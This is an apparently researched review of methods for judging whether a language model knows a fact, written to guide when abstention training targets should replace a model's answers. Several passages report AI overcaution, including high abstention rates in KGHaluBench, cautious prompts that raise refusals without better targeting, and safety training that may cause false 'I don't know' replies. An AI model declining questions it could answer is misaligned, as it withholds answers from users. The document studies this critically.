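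The popularity of the test subjects helps explain why other probes do so well. Among the least-viewed people on Wikipedia, 94 percent of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1 percent were associated ones. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 34 and 14 percent, so nearly three in ten errors were of the kind that probes miss. Aijaz and colleagues tested their probes on obscure facts, where associated errors should be rare. The same probes might do worse on the famous subjects users often ask about.

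Cheang and colleagues then trained Llama to abstain. They paired 1,000 errors of one kind with replies declining to answer, added 1,000 right answers unchanged, and tested the model on 200 new questions of each type. After training on unassociated errors, it abstained on 82 percent of new unassociated errors but only 28 percent of associated ones. The rate for associated errors was no higher than the 29.5 percent for questions it had answered correctly.

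After training on associated errors, the model abstained on only 33 percent of new associated errors and 23.5 percent of unassociated ones. The researchers trained it on just 2,000 examples, once each, and longer training might have achieved more. But the same amount of training was enough when the errors were unassociated.

### What the objection means for GeoDe

These results are consistent with GeoDe's gains and may partly explain them. The questions farthest from the boundary on the unknown side are probably mostly unassociated errors, since those look least like right answers. A model that learns to abstain on such errors generalizes well to new ones. By selecting these questions, GeoDe would then give the model cleaner examples of a pattern it can learn.

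Associated errors would tend to land on the other side of the boundary, sometimes far from it. GeoDe would keep some of them and pair each question with its answer from the answer key. For the Obama question, it would train the model to answer "Honolulu". This is better than the confidence-based method of Asaria and colleagues, which would train the model to repeat "Chicago". But if the model lacks the fact, the example teaches it a new one, with the side effects that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

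An and colleagues' tests on unanswerable questions fit this account, although the researchers don't report their results by type of error. On questions about invented things, Qwen3 8B abstained 94.5 percent of the time after GeoDe, using the question state, and 78.2 percent after R-Tuning. On questions with false premises about real things, the figures were 67.6 and 67.5 percent. The researchers suggest that familiar subjects make a model overconfident.

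A builder with an answer key can catch many of these cases by grading one answer to each question that the probe clearly classifies as known. If the answer is wrong, the likely causes are an associated error, a recall failure or a mistake in the key, and someone should check the question before it goes into the training set. Even correct labels may not help much, though. Cheang and colleagues had them for their associated errors, and the trained model still answered two-thirds of new questions of this kind. They recommend checking such answers against outside sources, because the model's hidden states are too weak a sign of such errors.

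## If a fact was in the training data, does the model know it?

A builder who has the corpus, the collection of training text, can search it for a fact instead of testing the model. If the corpus never mentions that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, the model can hardly have learned it. If a thousand pages mention it, we might expect the model to know it, but its presence in the corpus doesn't guarantee that. The model may not have encoded the fact, in which case no helpful context brings it out. Or it may have encoded the fact but be unable to recall it when someone asks an ordinary question.

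### Searching a corpus for a fact

The same fact can be worded in many ways, so a search for one sentence would miss most mentions of it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched for pairs of names instead. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They first used a program called an entity linker to tag the people, places and things in each document, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" counted as one person. Tagging 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

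BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten such documents and over 55 percent of those that had about 10,000. Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents for a chosen set of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents.

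These models are now several generations old, but newer work finds the same pattern. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the documents in an open corpus that contain a question's answer, using a language model to confirm each match. Nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in many documents as on those whose answers appeared in few.

The counts of matching documents are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27 percent contained something relevant, and the rest contained nothing useful. They also discarded questions with no matching documents, because a count of zero probably meant that the entity linker had made a mistake. Their results therefore provide little evidence about facts that are absent from a corpus.

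Entity linking also doesn't help with a question like "Who said 'I think, therefore I am'?", where the clue is a phrase. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted word sequences instead. They built a suffix array for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. A suffix array lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there. This puts identical sequences next to each other, so a program can count them quickly. They looked up sequences of one to five tokens from each question, and shorter ones from the answers of two models trained on that corpus.

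On trivia questions, the frequency of a question's wording in the training data only weakly separated right answers from hallucinations, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The model's average log-probability did better on every dataset. Very frequent answers were often wrong, apparently because the models produced stock phrases. Adding frequency counts to log-probability raised the best classifier's accuracy on TriviaQA from 77.6 to 78.1 percent. On Natural Questions, the best score rose from 64 to 73 percent, but results varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is uncertain.

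Such counts reveal little. In one of the paper's examples, a question asks who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, "published on Feb 21, 1848". The sequence "on Feb 21" appears about 29,000 times in the corpus, but nearly all of those passages must be about something else.

Better measures of exposure still leave much of the variation in recall unexplained. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fitted a curve that uses a model's size and a topic's frequency in training data to predict how well the model recalls scholarly references. Across 16 models, the curve accounted for about 60 percent of the variation. A builder could use such a curve to decide which questions to test first, but it is not accurate enough to label any single question.

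A count of zero would be more informative, provided that the search also caught nicknames, descriptions and pronouns. *LMEnt* (2025) offers a search close to this for small models trained on English Wikipedia. Its index finds every training passage that mentions a given person or thing, including passages that use only "he" or "the band", and shows the training step at which each one was used. But these models do noticeably worse than two similar open models, mostly because they fail to recall rare facts.

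### When outsiders can't search the corpus

Most builders can't run any of these searches on a leading commercial model because its developer keeps the corpus private, but the developer can. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes searching the company's own corpus for questions from its school and university tests and deleting the matches, so that the model couldn't score well by having seen the answers. Meta, as described earlier, writes its knowledge probes from passages in Llama 3's corpus.

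Outsiders have to estimate how often a fact appears in a model's training data. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues took their counts from a smaller public collection and scaled them up. This is fairly reasonable, since trivia questions ranked in much the same order across the five public corpora they compared, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. But all of that text was English. Yandex chose and expanded its training data with Russian users in mind, and its model scores 86.5 percent on a Russian fact test, compared with 83.2 percent for a DeepSeek model more than three times its size. On the English TriviaQA, the DeepSeek model leads by 89.4 to 79.0. Counts from a general English corpus would have been a poor guide to what the Yandex model knows.

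Fame can also stand in for a count of how often a fact appeared in the training data. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 references to computer science papers and used each real paper's citation count as this substitute. The more citations a paper had, the closer the model's reference was to the real one, with a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale. Above about 1,200 citations, the references were nearly word for word.

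The sample is small, and the model chose the papers itself. The amount of exposure GPT-4.1 needed varied by detail. It got titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts, but journals and page numbers only at far higher ones, and it was unreliable on publication years at every citation count. Labelling every detail of a well-cited paper "known" would therefore teach a model to guess the year.

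### Testing storage without the corpus

Calderon and colleagues avoid searching the corpus by using text that a model has very probably read. They stop the text just before a fact and see whether the model can supply it. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers nearly always include in training.

To build it, they sampled 10,000 pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out names, dates and other details that the preceding text narrows down to a single answer without making it easy to guess. Gemini then wrote questions about each detail and used web search to reject any with more than one possible answer. A fact was removed if any of its questions was rejected.

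Each surviving fact has ten questions. One fact comes from the page on Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of its ten questions test encoding:

- **Completion.** The model receives the page's text up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it.
- **Question in context.** The model receives the same text, but with a question about the bassist in place of the unfinished sentence. This helps with chat models, which may not continue a text as a base model would.

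Four more are ordinary questions with no supporting text. Two ask who the bassist was, and two ask which band Bobby Paterson formed with the others. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

The model answers every question eight times. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right on either encoding test. It counts as known only if the same is true on all four ordinary questions. The researchers ask the ordinary questions both with and without thinking, which is intermediate text the model writes before it answers. They test encoding only without thinking, so that the model can't work the answer out from other facts.

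These results sort the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 32.8 |
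| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 35.3 |

GPT-5 encodes 95 percent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98 percent. Yet 34 percent of all the facts are ones that GPT-5 has encoded but fails to recall without thinking, and for Gemini 3 Pro the figure is 26 percent. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovers 40 to 65 percent of such encoded facts, but less than 20 percent of the facts that a model hasn't encoded. This difference supports the encoding test, since thinking should mostly help a model find what it has already stored.

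Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at recalling them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 percent, while the share of facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking rose from about 14 to 40 percent.

Recall failures are also more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent from the popular pages but only 63.3 percent from the obscure ones. For the newest models, much of the difficulty with rare facts seems to be in recalling them, whereas Kandpal and colleagues had taken low accuracy on such facts as a sign that models fail to learn them.

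Reversed questions produced a similar gap. GPT-5 answered forward questions correctly for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, but reversed questions for 74 percent. The reversed questions were no harder than the forward ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

### How far to trust the five profiles

The 95 to 98 percent figures depend on the choice of facts. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models had probably encoded, so they could study small models too. The same models would presumably encode a smaller share of facts from local newspapers.

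The test for "known" is also too strict for abstention labels because it requires correct answers in both directions. If GPT-5 answers the forward questions correctly for 82.9 percent of its encoded facts, it fails those questions for about 16 percent of all facts in the set, roughly half of the 34 percent above. A builder labelling a question should use the model's result on that question, because the model may need different training replies for the two directions.

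The text before the answer might also help a model guess a fact it never stored, such as a name in a passage about a Scottish band of the 1980s. This probably isn't common, since the smallest Gemma model received the same text and passed the encoding test on only 14 percent of the facts. But larger models are better at using clues, so some of their "encoded" facts may be guesses.

### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

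Naming a bassist involves nothing to work out, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help a model do it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, all of which can answer with thinking on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question from SimpleQA Verified and to each of 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates.

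Their main measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. Thinking raised pass@*k* for every model on both question sets, and the gain often grew with *k*. The score nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3 on SimpleQA Verified. Thinking helped no more on questions that the benchmark marks as needing several steps than on simple ones, so the models were probably recalling more and not just reasoning better.

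But with 100 attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. One of the paper's examples asks what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 instead of 2018. A model that guesses recent years would soon reach the right one. The gains on single answers are better evidence, and the researchers traced them to two causes.

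The first is extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original's length. This filler contains no information, but accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

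The other cause is that the model writes out related facts, which help it recall the answer. Gemini gave the wrong answer when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but got it right when it could think and list the kings in order. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@*k*. In the Nepal example, the list of the first nine kings was enough for the model to answer correctly.

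The reminders can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check every fact in the thinking text. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 percent of answers were right when all of these facts were true, and 32.2 percent were right when at least one was false. Most of that gap arises because hard questions produce both false reminders and wrong answers. Among answers to the same question, the gap was much smaller but did not disappear.

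These results mean that a label made with thinking off doesn't show builders what the model can recall with thinking on. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, even with thinking on, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can by default, and that telling them to think step by step, which they don't need for mathematics, can help them answer trivia questions.

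The effect of thinking also depends on the type of model. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made GPT-5 and the Gemini models right more consistently. When they merely instructed the Gemma 3 models to reason first, the models produced a right answer at least once for more questions but gave it reliably for fewer. If a builder counts a fact as known only when most answers are right, thinking could therefore move some facts out of the known group.

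### Supplying the first piece of the answer

People can often produce a word that is on the tip of their tongue once they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open models. When a model answered a question wrongly, they started its reply with the first token of the right answer and let it continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions, excluding those with one-token answers.

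Giving a model the first token of the right answer also gives it a hint. A model that knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics might still say "Paris" if told that the host city starts with "P". For questions where the right first token wasn't among the model's leading candidates, the researchers therefore compared it with a wrong one, such as "L" for London, that began the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. If the token had served only as a hint, the models should have continued both starts with equal confidence. The four models continued the right start more confidently 60 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

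This shows that the models had stored something about many of these answers, but the preference is modest, and some of the corrected errors must be guesses. In a second check, without the cue, Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering and had 16 attempts at each question. It found the right answer to 77 percent of the questions whose answers the cue had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all the questions it had got wrong.

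The researchers also ran the test in seven languages. The gains were smallest in Arabic and Russian, partly because the first token in those languages is often a single letter, which gives the model less information.

### The case for missing knowledge

Aijaz and colleagues, who tested five models on the obscure facts about Arab culture discussed earlier, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Calderon and colleagues. They argue that the facts the models fail on are missing from the models, rather than stored but inaccessible. They use two measurements to answer the objection that the models should have read these facts because developers usually train on Wikipedia.

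The researchers conclude that the models have no sizable store of facts that they know but won't state. Depending on the model, 91 to 98 percent of the unknown facts appeared in none of eight answers. The researchers also rely on a hidden-state probe, but as the previous section explained, it can't tell a missing fact from a stored one that the model never produces.

Their experiments with thinking point the same way. As noted earlier, thinking raised the share of facts that Gemma 4 12B knew in Arabic by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also varied how hard gpt-oss-120B thinks, which users can set to low, medium or high:

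| Effort | Average thinking tokens | Known in Arabic | Known in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

Twenty times as much thinking added less than five percentage points in Arabic and less than two in English. At high effort, nearly half of the attempts ran out of space before the model answered, so the last row is less reliable. The researchers think it is too favourable because it leaves out many facts on which the model never finished. They reran 6,000 unfinished cases from Gemma with more space, and only 1.3 percent turned out to be known.

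They also report that at least 98.8 percent of the thinking tokens spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This adds little, because a fact counts as unknown only if the model nearly always gets it wrong.

### Do the two studies conflict?

They conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they differ in the facts, the models and the test.

Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded, while Aijaz and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to lack. The models that encoded 95 percent or more are among the strongest commercial ones, but Aijaz and colleagues tested open models. The closest match between the two studies is their Gemma models. Gemma 3 12B failed to recall 76 percent of the WikiProfile facts directly, and it had encoded only about half of those. Since the WikiProfile facts were chosen to be easy to store, a model of this size probably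 lacks a larger share of the obscure Arabic facts that it misses.

The most important difference is that Aijaz and colleagues asked each question with a short instruction to answer concisely, and never supplied the text that the fact came from. Their test therefore couldn't identify facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall. With only ordinary questions, Gemma 3 12B's recall failures would have looked the same as its encoding failures.

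The weak effect of thinking is better evidence for missing knowledge, but only if thinking would have recovered the facts had they been stored. With thinking, Gemma 3 12B recovered about 18 percent of the WikiProfile facts that it had encoded but couldn't recall directly. If Gemma 4 12B recovered obscure Arabic facts at the same rate, its 2.5-point gain from thinking would imply that it had stored about 14 percent of the facts but couldn't recall them directly. This estimate is very rough because the two studies define "known" differently. If thinking works less well on obscure Arabic facts, that share could be much larger.

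Models must have at least partly stored some of the facts counted as unknown. For gpt-oss-120B, 75.2 percent of the facts were unknown in Arabic and 67.2 percent were unknown in English. So for at least 8 percent of the facts, the model produced the answer at least some of the time in English but almost never in Arabic. Some of this may be because the researchers had a model write the English and Arabic questions separately, and the English ones may sometimes be easier. But Sok and colleagues found a far larger gap when they gave Llama 3.1 8B the same general-knowledge questions in both languages. It answered 37.9 percent correctly in English and 9.3 percent in Arabic. It must have stored the facts behind most of that difference, unless the grader wrongly rejected many Arabic answers.

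Aijaz and colleagues partly concede the point when they write that the gap is real "for any practical purpose", whether it lies in storage or in extraction. That is fair for someone deciding whether to trust the model's answer today, but less so for someone building training data, because further training might let the model recall a fact it has stored. The next section considers when to teach the answer instead of "I don't know".

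The evidence so far makes it likely that small open models lack most of these obscure facts and that the strongest models have stored most of the facts found on ordinary Wikipedia pages. It doesn't show how many of the unknown Arabic facts are stored but not recalled.

### An experiment that would decide it

The two studies could be combined. Aijaz and colleagues kept the sentence that supports each fact, and the article it came from is known. Someone could take 2,000 facts that Gemma 4 12B never produced in eight attempts, give the model each fact's source article up to the point where the answer appears, and run the two WikiProfile encoding tests. The tests should cover both Arabic and English, since the fact may have appeared in the training data in either language.

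The experiment would also need a control for guessing. The researchers could run the same tests on similar facts from events that took place after the model's training data ended, which it can't have stored. Let *h* be the share of unknown facts that the context brings out, and *g* the share of these new facts that the model gets right from the context alone. If the two sets are equally easy to guess, the share of unknown facts that the model has encoded is about

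*s* = (*h* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

For example, if the context brought out 30 percent of the unknown facts and 10 percent of the new ones, *s* would be 0.2/0.9, or about 22 percent. With 2,000 facts, the sampling error in *h* would be about two percentage points. A value of *s* near zero would support Aijaz and colleagues, and a large value would mean that many of their unknown facts are recall failures.

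Repeating the test on a model with a public corpus would separate all three claims, because the researchers could also check whether each fact was in the training text. The experiment needn't cost much, since it needs only two of the ten questions for each fact, and Calderon and colleagues say that profiling a leading commercial model on all ten for every fact costs about $500 in total.

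## When should the fact replace the model's "I don't know"?

A builder who keeps a model's "I don't know" as the training target is relying on the model's prediction that it would fail, and that prediction can be wrong. For example, Model C abstains on the Boardwalk question but names Oasis every time it has to name a band.

### What makes a model abstain

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps behind such replies in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They looked for features, patterns of activation that tend to appear with a particular concept. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises their finding that features for known names suppress the model's default tendency to decline to answer.

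When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default in any conversation with a user, produced this reply. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed that group, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features while asking about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

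This arrangement can fail in both directions, because recognising a name isn't the same as knowing the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to weaken the default. A model could also fail to give a fact it had stored about an obscure person, because it didn't recognise the name strongly enough to overcome the default. The model did decline to name a paper by a less famous researcher, but that doesn't show it could have named one.

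In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The forum post extends their work beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and manipulating the features still works on this wrong answer. The features therefore seem to track familiarity, whether or not what the model learned is true.

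A more recent study casts doubt on how much a model normally relies on these features. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reproduced the original result in Gemma, where boosting the unknown-name feature raised abstention on 400 questions about unfamiliar things from 33 to 79 percent. But the boost pushed the feature far beyond any value it normally takes. At a high but natural value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Che and Li also copied the feature's value from questions about unfamiliar things into matched questions about familiar ones. This reproduced about 12 percent of the normal difference in abstention, also too little to distinguish from zero.

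Che and Li didn't test Claude, although Anthropic's researchers had also needed unusually strong interventions. They got larger effects from a broader measure of familiarity, the average difference between a model's hidden states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this measure reproduced 89 percent of the difference in abstention, but removing it eliminated only 7 percent. In Gemma, the figures were 27 and 61 percent. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an internal direction that perfectly separated invented names from real ones but made a refusal less likely. Familiarity probably influences abstention, but a builder can't yet use a single internal signal to decide whether an "I don't know" is justified.

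Che and Li asked about the same things under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. A builder who tests only the rare name will sometimes label a fact as unknown to the model when the model only failed to recognise the name.

An abstention can also come from general caution. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared questions that models decline because they lack the answer with similar questions that they decline as unsafe. Both kinds of refusal shifted the models' internal states in largely the same direction. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also classified 80 to 86 percent of knowledge cases correctly, while one trained on knowledge refusals classified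 only 58 to 63 percent of safety cases correctly (50 percent is chance). This makes it plausible that safety training produces some false "I don't know" replies. Teaching abstention before safety preserved the models' factual accuracy, whereas the opposite order substantially reduced it.

### Forcing a second answer

The simplest way to check an abstention is to ask the question again, require an answer and grade it. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests self-knowledge in the reverse order. The model first answers the question and then, in a separate conversation, predicts whether it can answer correctly. This keeps the first answer from influencing the prediction.

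Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, built a measure called the Refusal Index from forced answers. In the first pass, the model may answer or abstain. In the second, it gets only the questions it abstained on and is told to always answer. The researchers then know, for every question, whether the model first abstained and whether any answer it gave was wrong.

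The index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of abstaining on a question and its chance of getting that question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Since one reply per question doesn't reveal either chance, Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation indirectly. They assume that each question has two hidden scores, both following a bell curve, with correlation *ρ*. The model abstains if one score is above a threshold and is wrong if the other is above its own threshold. The observed rates of abstention and error fix the thresholds. The researchers choose the *ρ* that best fits the counts and convert it to a rank correlation:

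Refusal Index = (6/*π*) arcsin(*ρ*/2).

Suppose a model abstains on 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 wrong if it had to answer them all. In this evenly split case, *ρ* = sin(2*π*(*x* − 0.25)), where *x* is the share of all questions on which the model both abstains and would be wrong. If it would be wrong on 350 of the 500 questions it abstained on, *x* is 0.35, *ρ* is about 0.59 and the index is about 0.57. If it would be wrong on only 250 of them, abstention is no better than tossing a coin, and the index is 0.

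The table gives some of the results on SimpleQA, in percentages except for the last column.

| Model | Abstained | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 9 | 58 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93 | 2 | 37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 74 | 5 | 20 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 34 | 36 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41 | 8 | 14 | 0.12 |

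None of the 16 models scored close to 1 on the index. A model's score was more closely tied to who developed it than to its size or accuracy. Prompting a model to be more cautious changed how often it abstained but had little effect on the index. Across four prompts, the index typically varied by about 9 percent of its average, compared with 19 to 47 percent for the other measures. So a cautious prompt seems to make a model abstain more often without making it much better at choosing when to abstain.

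The index doesn't measure how many abstentions were mistakes. Both Claude models score 0.52, but working backwards through the formula suggests that Sonnet 4 could have correctly answered about a fifth of the questions it abstained on, and 3.5 Haiku only about 7 percent. Sonnet 4 can answer more questions correctly, so more of its abstentions can be mistakes. The graded list of forced answers is therefore more useful than the index for making training data.

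Raw abstention rates show even less about whether a model knows the answer. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for a short description of a randomly chosen person or thing, including three specific facts. GPT-oss-20B abstained on 55.9 percent of the questions, GPT-5 mini on 49.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 on 49.4 percent. Robertson and colleagues call this over-abstaining, but they didn't force the models to answer, so some or most of these abstentions may have been justified.

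In one of their comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a description that broadly fitted the subject for 38.8 percent of the questions, but Llama abstained on 31.2 percent and Gemma on only 2.5 percent. Nearly all of Gemma's additional replies were hallucinations, so Llama apparently lost few good answers by abstaining more often.

### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

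A wrong forced answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, since the prompt may have caused the error. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) introduced WACK ("Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge"), a way to separate these two causes. Their later *HACK* study builds on it.

WACK uses the same six-answer test as *HACK* to decide what a model knows. It attributes errors on unknown facts to ignorance. If the model knows a fact but gets it wrong when asked again in a setting that might mislead it, WACK counts this as an error despite knowledge. Besides the lead-ins already described, the researchers tried three worked examples with false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. These examples made the models fail on 11 to 24 percent of the facts they had reliably produced.

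The researchers then tested whether adding an instruction to be entirely factual and precise would correct each kind of error. They used 500 errors of each kind for each combination of model, question set and misleading setting. The instruction corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, but only 0.8 to 3.2 percent of the errors they made from ignorance.

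The large gap supports treating errors despite knowledge differently from errors from ignorance, though the way the questions were selected explains part of it. The model had answered each question in the first group correctly six times and had failed each question in the second group six times, so almost any change of prompt would help the first group more. Prompting also left about half or more of the errors despite knowledge in every case. For errors from ignorance, Simhi and colleagues recommend consulting an outside source or abstaining. But six failures are weak evidence of ignorance, so a builder should test further before writing the abstention.

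### A procedure for overriding an abstention

A builder can run these tests in sequence, starting with the one that takes the least work. At each step, the builder grades the model's answers against the answer key and moves only the questions the model still fails to the next test. The tests come from published studies, but the order and the training targets below are a proposal that still needs testing as a whole.

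1. **Force an answer.** Remove the option to abstain. A correct answer is a reason to sample further, since it may be luck.
2. **Sample.** Collect eight or ten forced answers and compare the share that are right with the threshold for the chosen penalty.
3. **Reword.** Use the subject's most common name, try several phrasings and remove any misleading material from the prompt.
4. **Allow thinking.** Let the model write intermediate text, and prompt it to recall related facts before answering.
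5. **Supply the source context.** Give the model the passage that contains the fact, cut off just before the answer, and compare the result with the control for guessing described in the previous section.

The instructions in the fourth step can make a large difference. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 about obscure people and things in three ways. It got 43.0 percent right when it answered directly, 50.5 percent when it also explained its answer, and 56.9 percent when the prompt told it to go through related facts first. But *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports gains of only 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points from telling gpt-oss-20B, which reasons by default, to think step by step.

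The training target depends on which test first brings out the fact:

| Result | Target |
|---|---|
| Forced answers are reliably right | The model's own correct answer |
| Answers are reliably right only after rewording | The model's own correct answer, for the original wording too |
| Answers are reliably right only with thinking | Reasoning that reaches the answer, if users will get a model that can think; otherwise, omission |
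| The fact appears only with its source context | Omission from fine-tuning |
| The fact never appears | Abstention |
| The share of right answers stays close to the threshold | Omission |

Teaching the answer in the second row carries some risk, because the model currently fails on that wording, but the best available evidence favours it. Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by training on facts that a model produced after some sets of worked examples but not others. A fact that the model recalls under some wordings but not others is similar.

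In the third row, the builder should check the reasoning as well as the answer, since a model can reach the right name through false statements. The source-context test is also worth running here. If the model fails that test but answers correctly with thinking, it may have inferred the answer or guessed. Calderon and colleagues consider such successes less reliable and warn that relying on them may encourage hallucinations.

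For Model C, the procedure ends at the second step, and "Oasis" replaces "I don't know". For Model B, the procedure would continue past that step. If Model B named various Manchester bands for every wording of the question, with and without thinking, but completed a passage about the club with "Oasis", the fourth row would apply.

### The fact that only its source brings out

The case for teaching Model B the answer is that its weights already contain the fact. Training it to abstain would make it less likely to retrieve that fact, and users would lose an answer that better training might recover. The abstention may also teach it little. Model B's wrong answers are real associations with the club's city, and Cheang and colleagues found that training on such errors made a model abstain on only a third of new ones.

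The argument against replacing "I don't know" with the fact is that a user's question won't include the source passage. Model B almost never produces "Oasis" without the passage, so fine-tuning on that answer resembles training on an unknown fact, which Gekhman and colleagues found harms other answers. Even if the model learned this one name, it might also learn to assert a name whenever a subject seems familiar. A model can also pass the source-context test by guessing well, without having stored the fact.

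No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to settle this question by training on facts that a model had produced from source context but not when asked ordinary questions. Two experiments come close, and both suggest that the training method matters more than whether the training set includes these facts.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, told them to answer without reasoning, and excluded test questions about facts that appeared in the training set. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2 to 46.4 percent. After ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, it was 29.5 percent.

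The researchers then grouped the training questions by how many of 128 sampled answers to each were right before training. They trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from three of these groups. The table shows how much of the full training set's improvement each group produced, averaged over the models and two question sets.

| Right answers in 128 samples | Share of the full improvement |
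|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

Questions that a sampling test would label unknown were the most useful for improving recall. The models occasionally answered some of them correctly during training, and rewarding those answers made them more likely. The benefit extended to facts outside the training set. On Natural Questions, the trained models correctly answered 6 to 13 percent of the test questions that a model had never got right in 128 attempts before training.

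These results don't show that the models had encoded all the hard facts. Yang and colleagues treat the count of right answers as a measure of how easily a model produces a fact, not as proof of what it has stored. Some rewarded answers must have been lucky guesses. The method also depends on the model sometimes answering correctly. On SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4 to 5 percent accuracy, it gave no meaningful improvement. On Natural Questions, a strict string-matching grader eliminated most of the gain because it rejected too many of the rare correct answers.

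More importantly for abstention data, the main results measure only accuracy. Gao and colleagues' models stopped abstaining under the same reward, so better recall could come with more false answers to questions the model can't answer.

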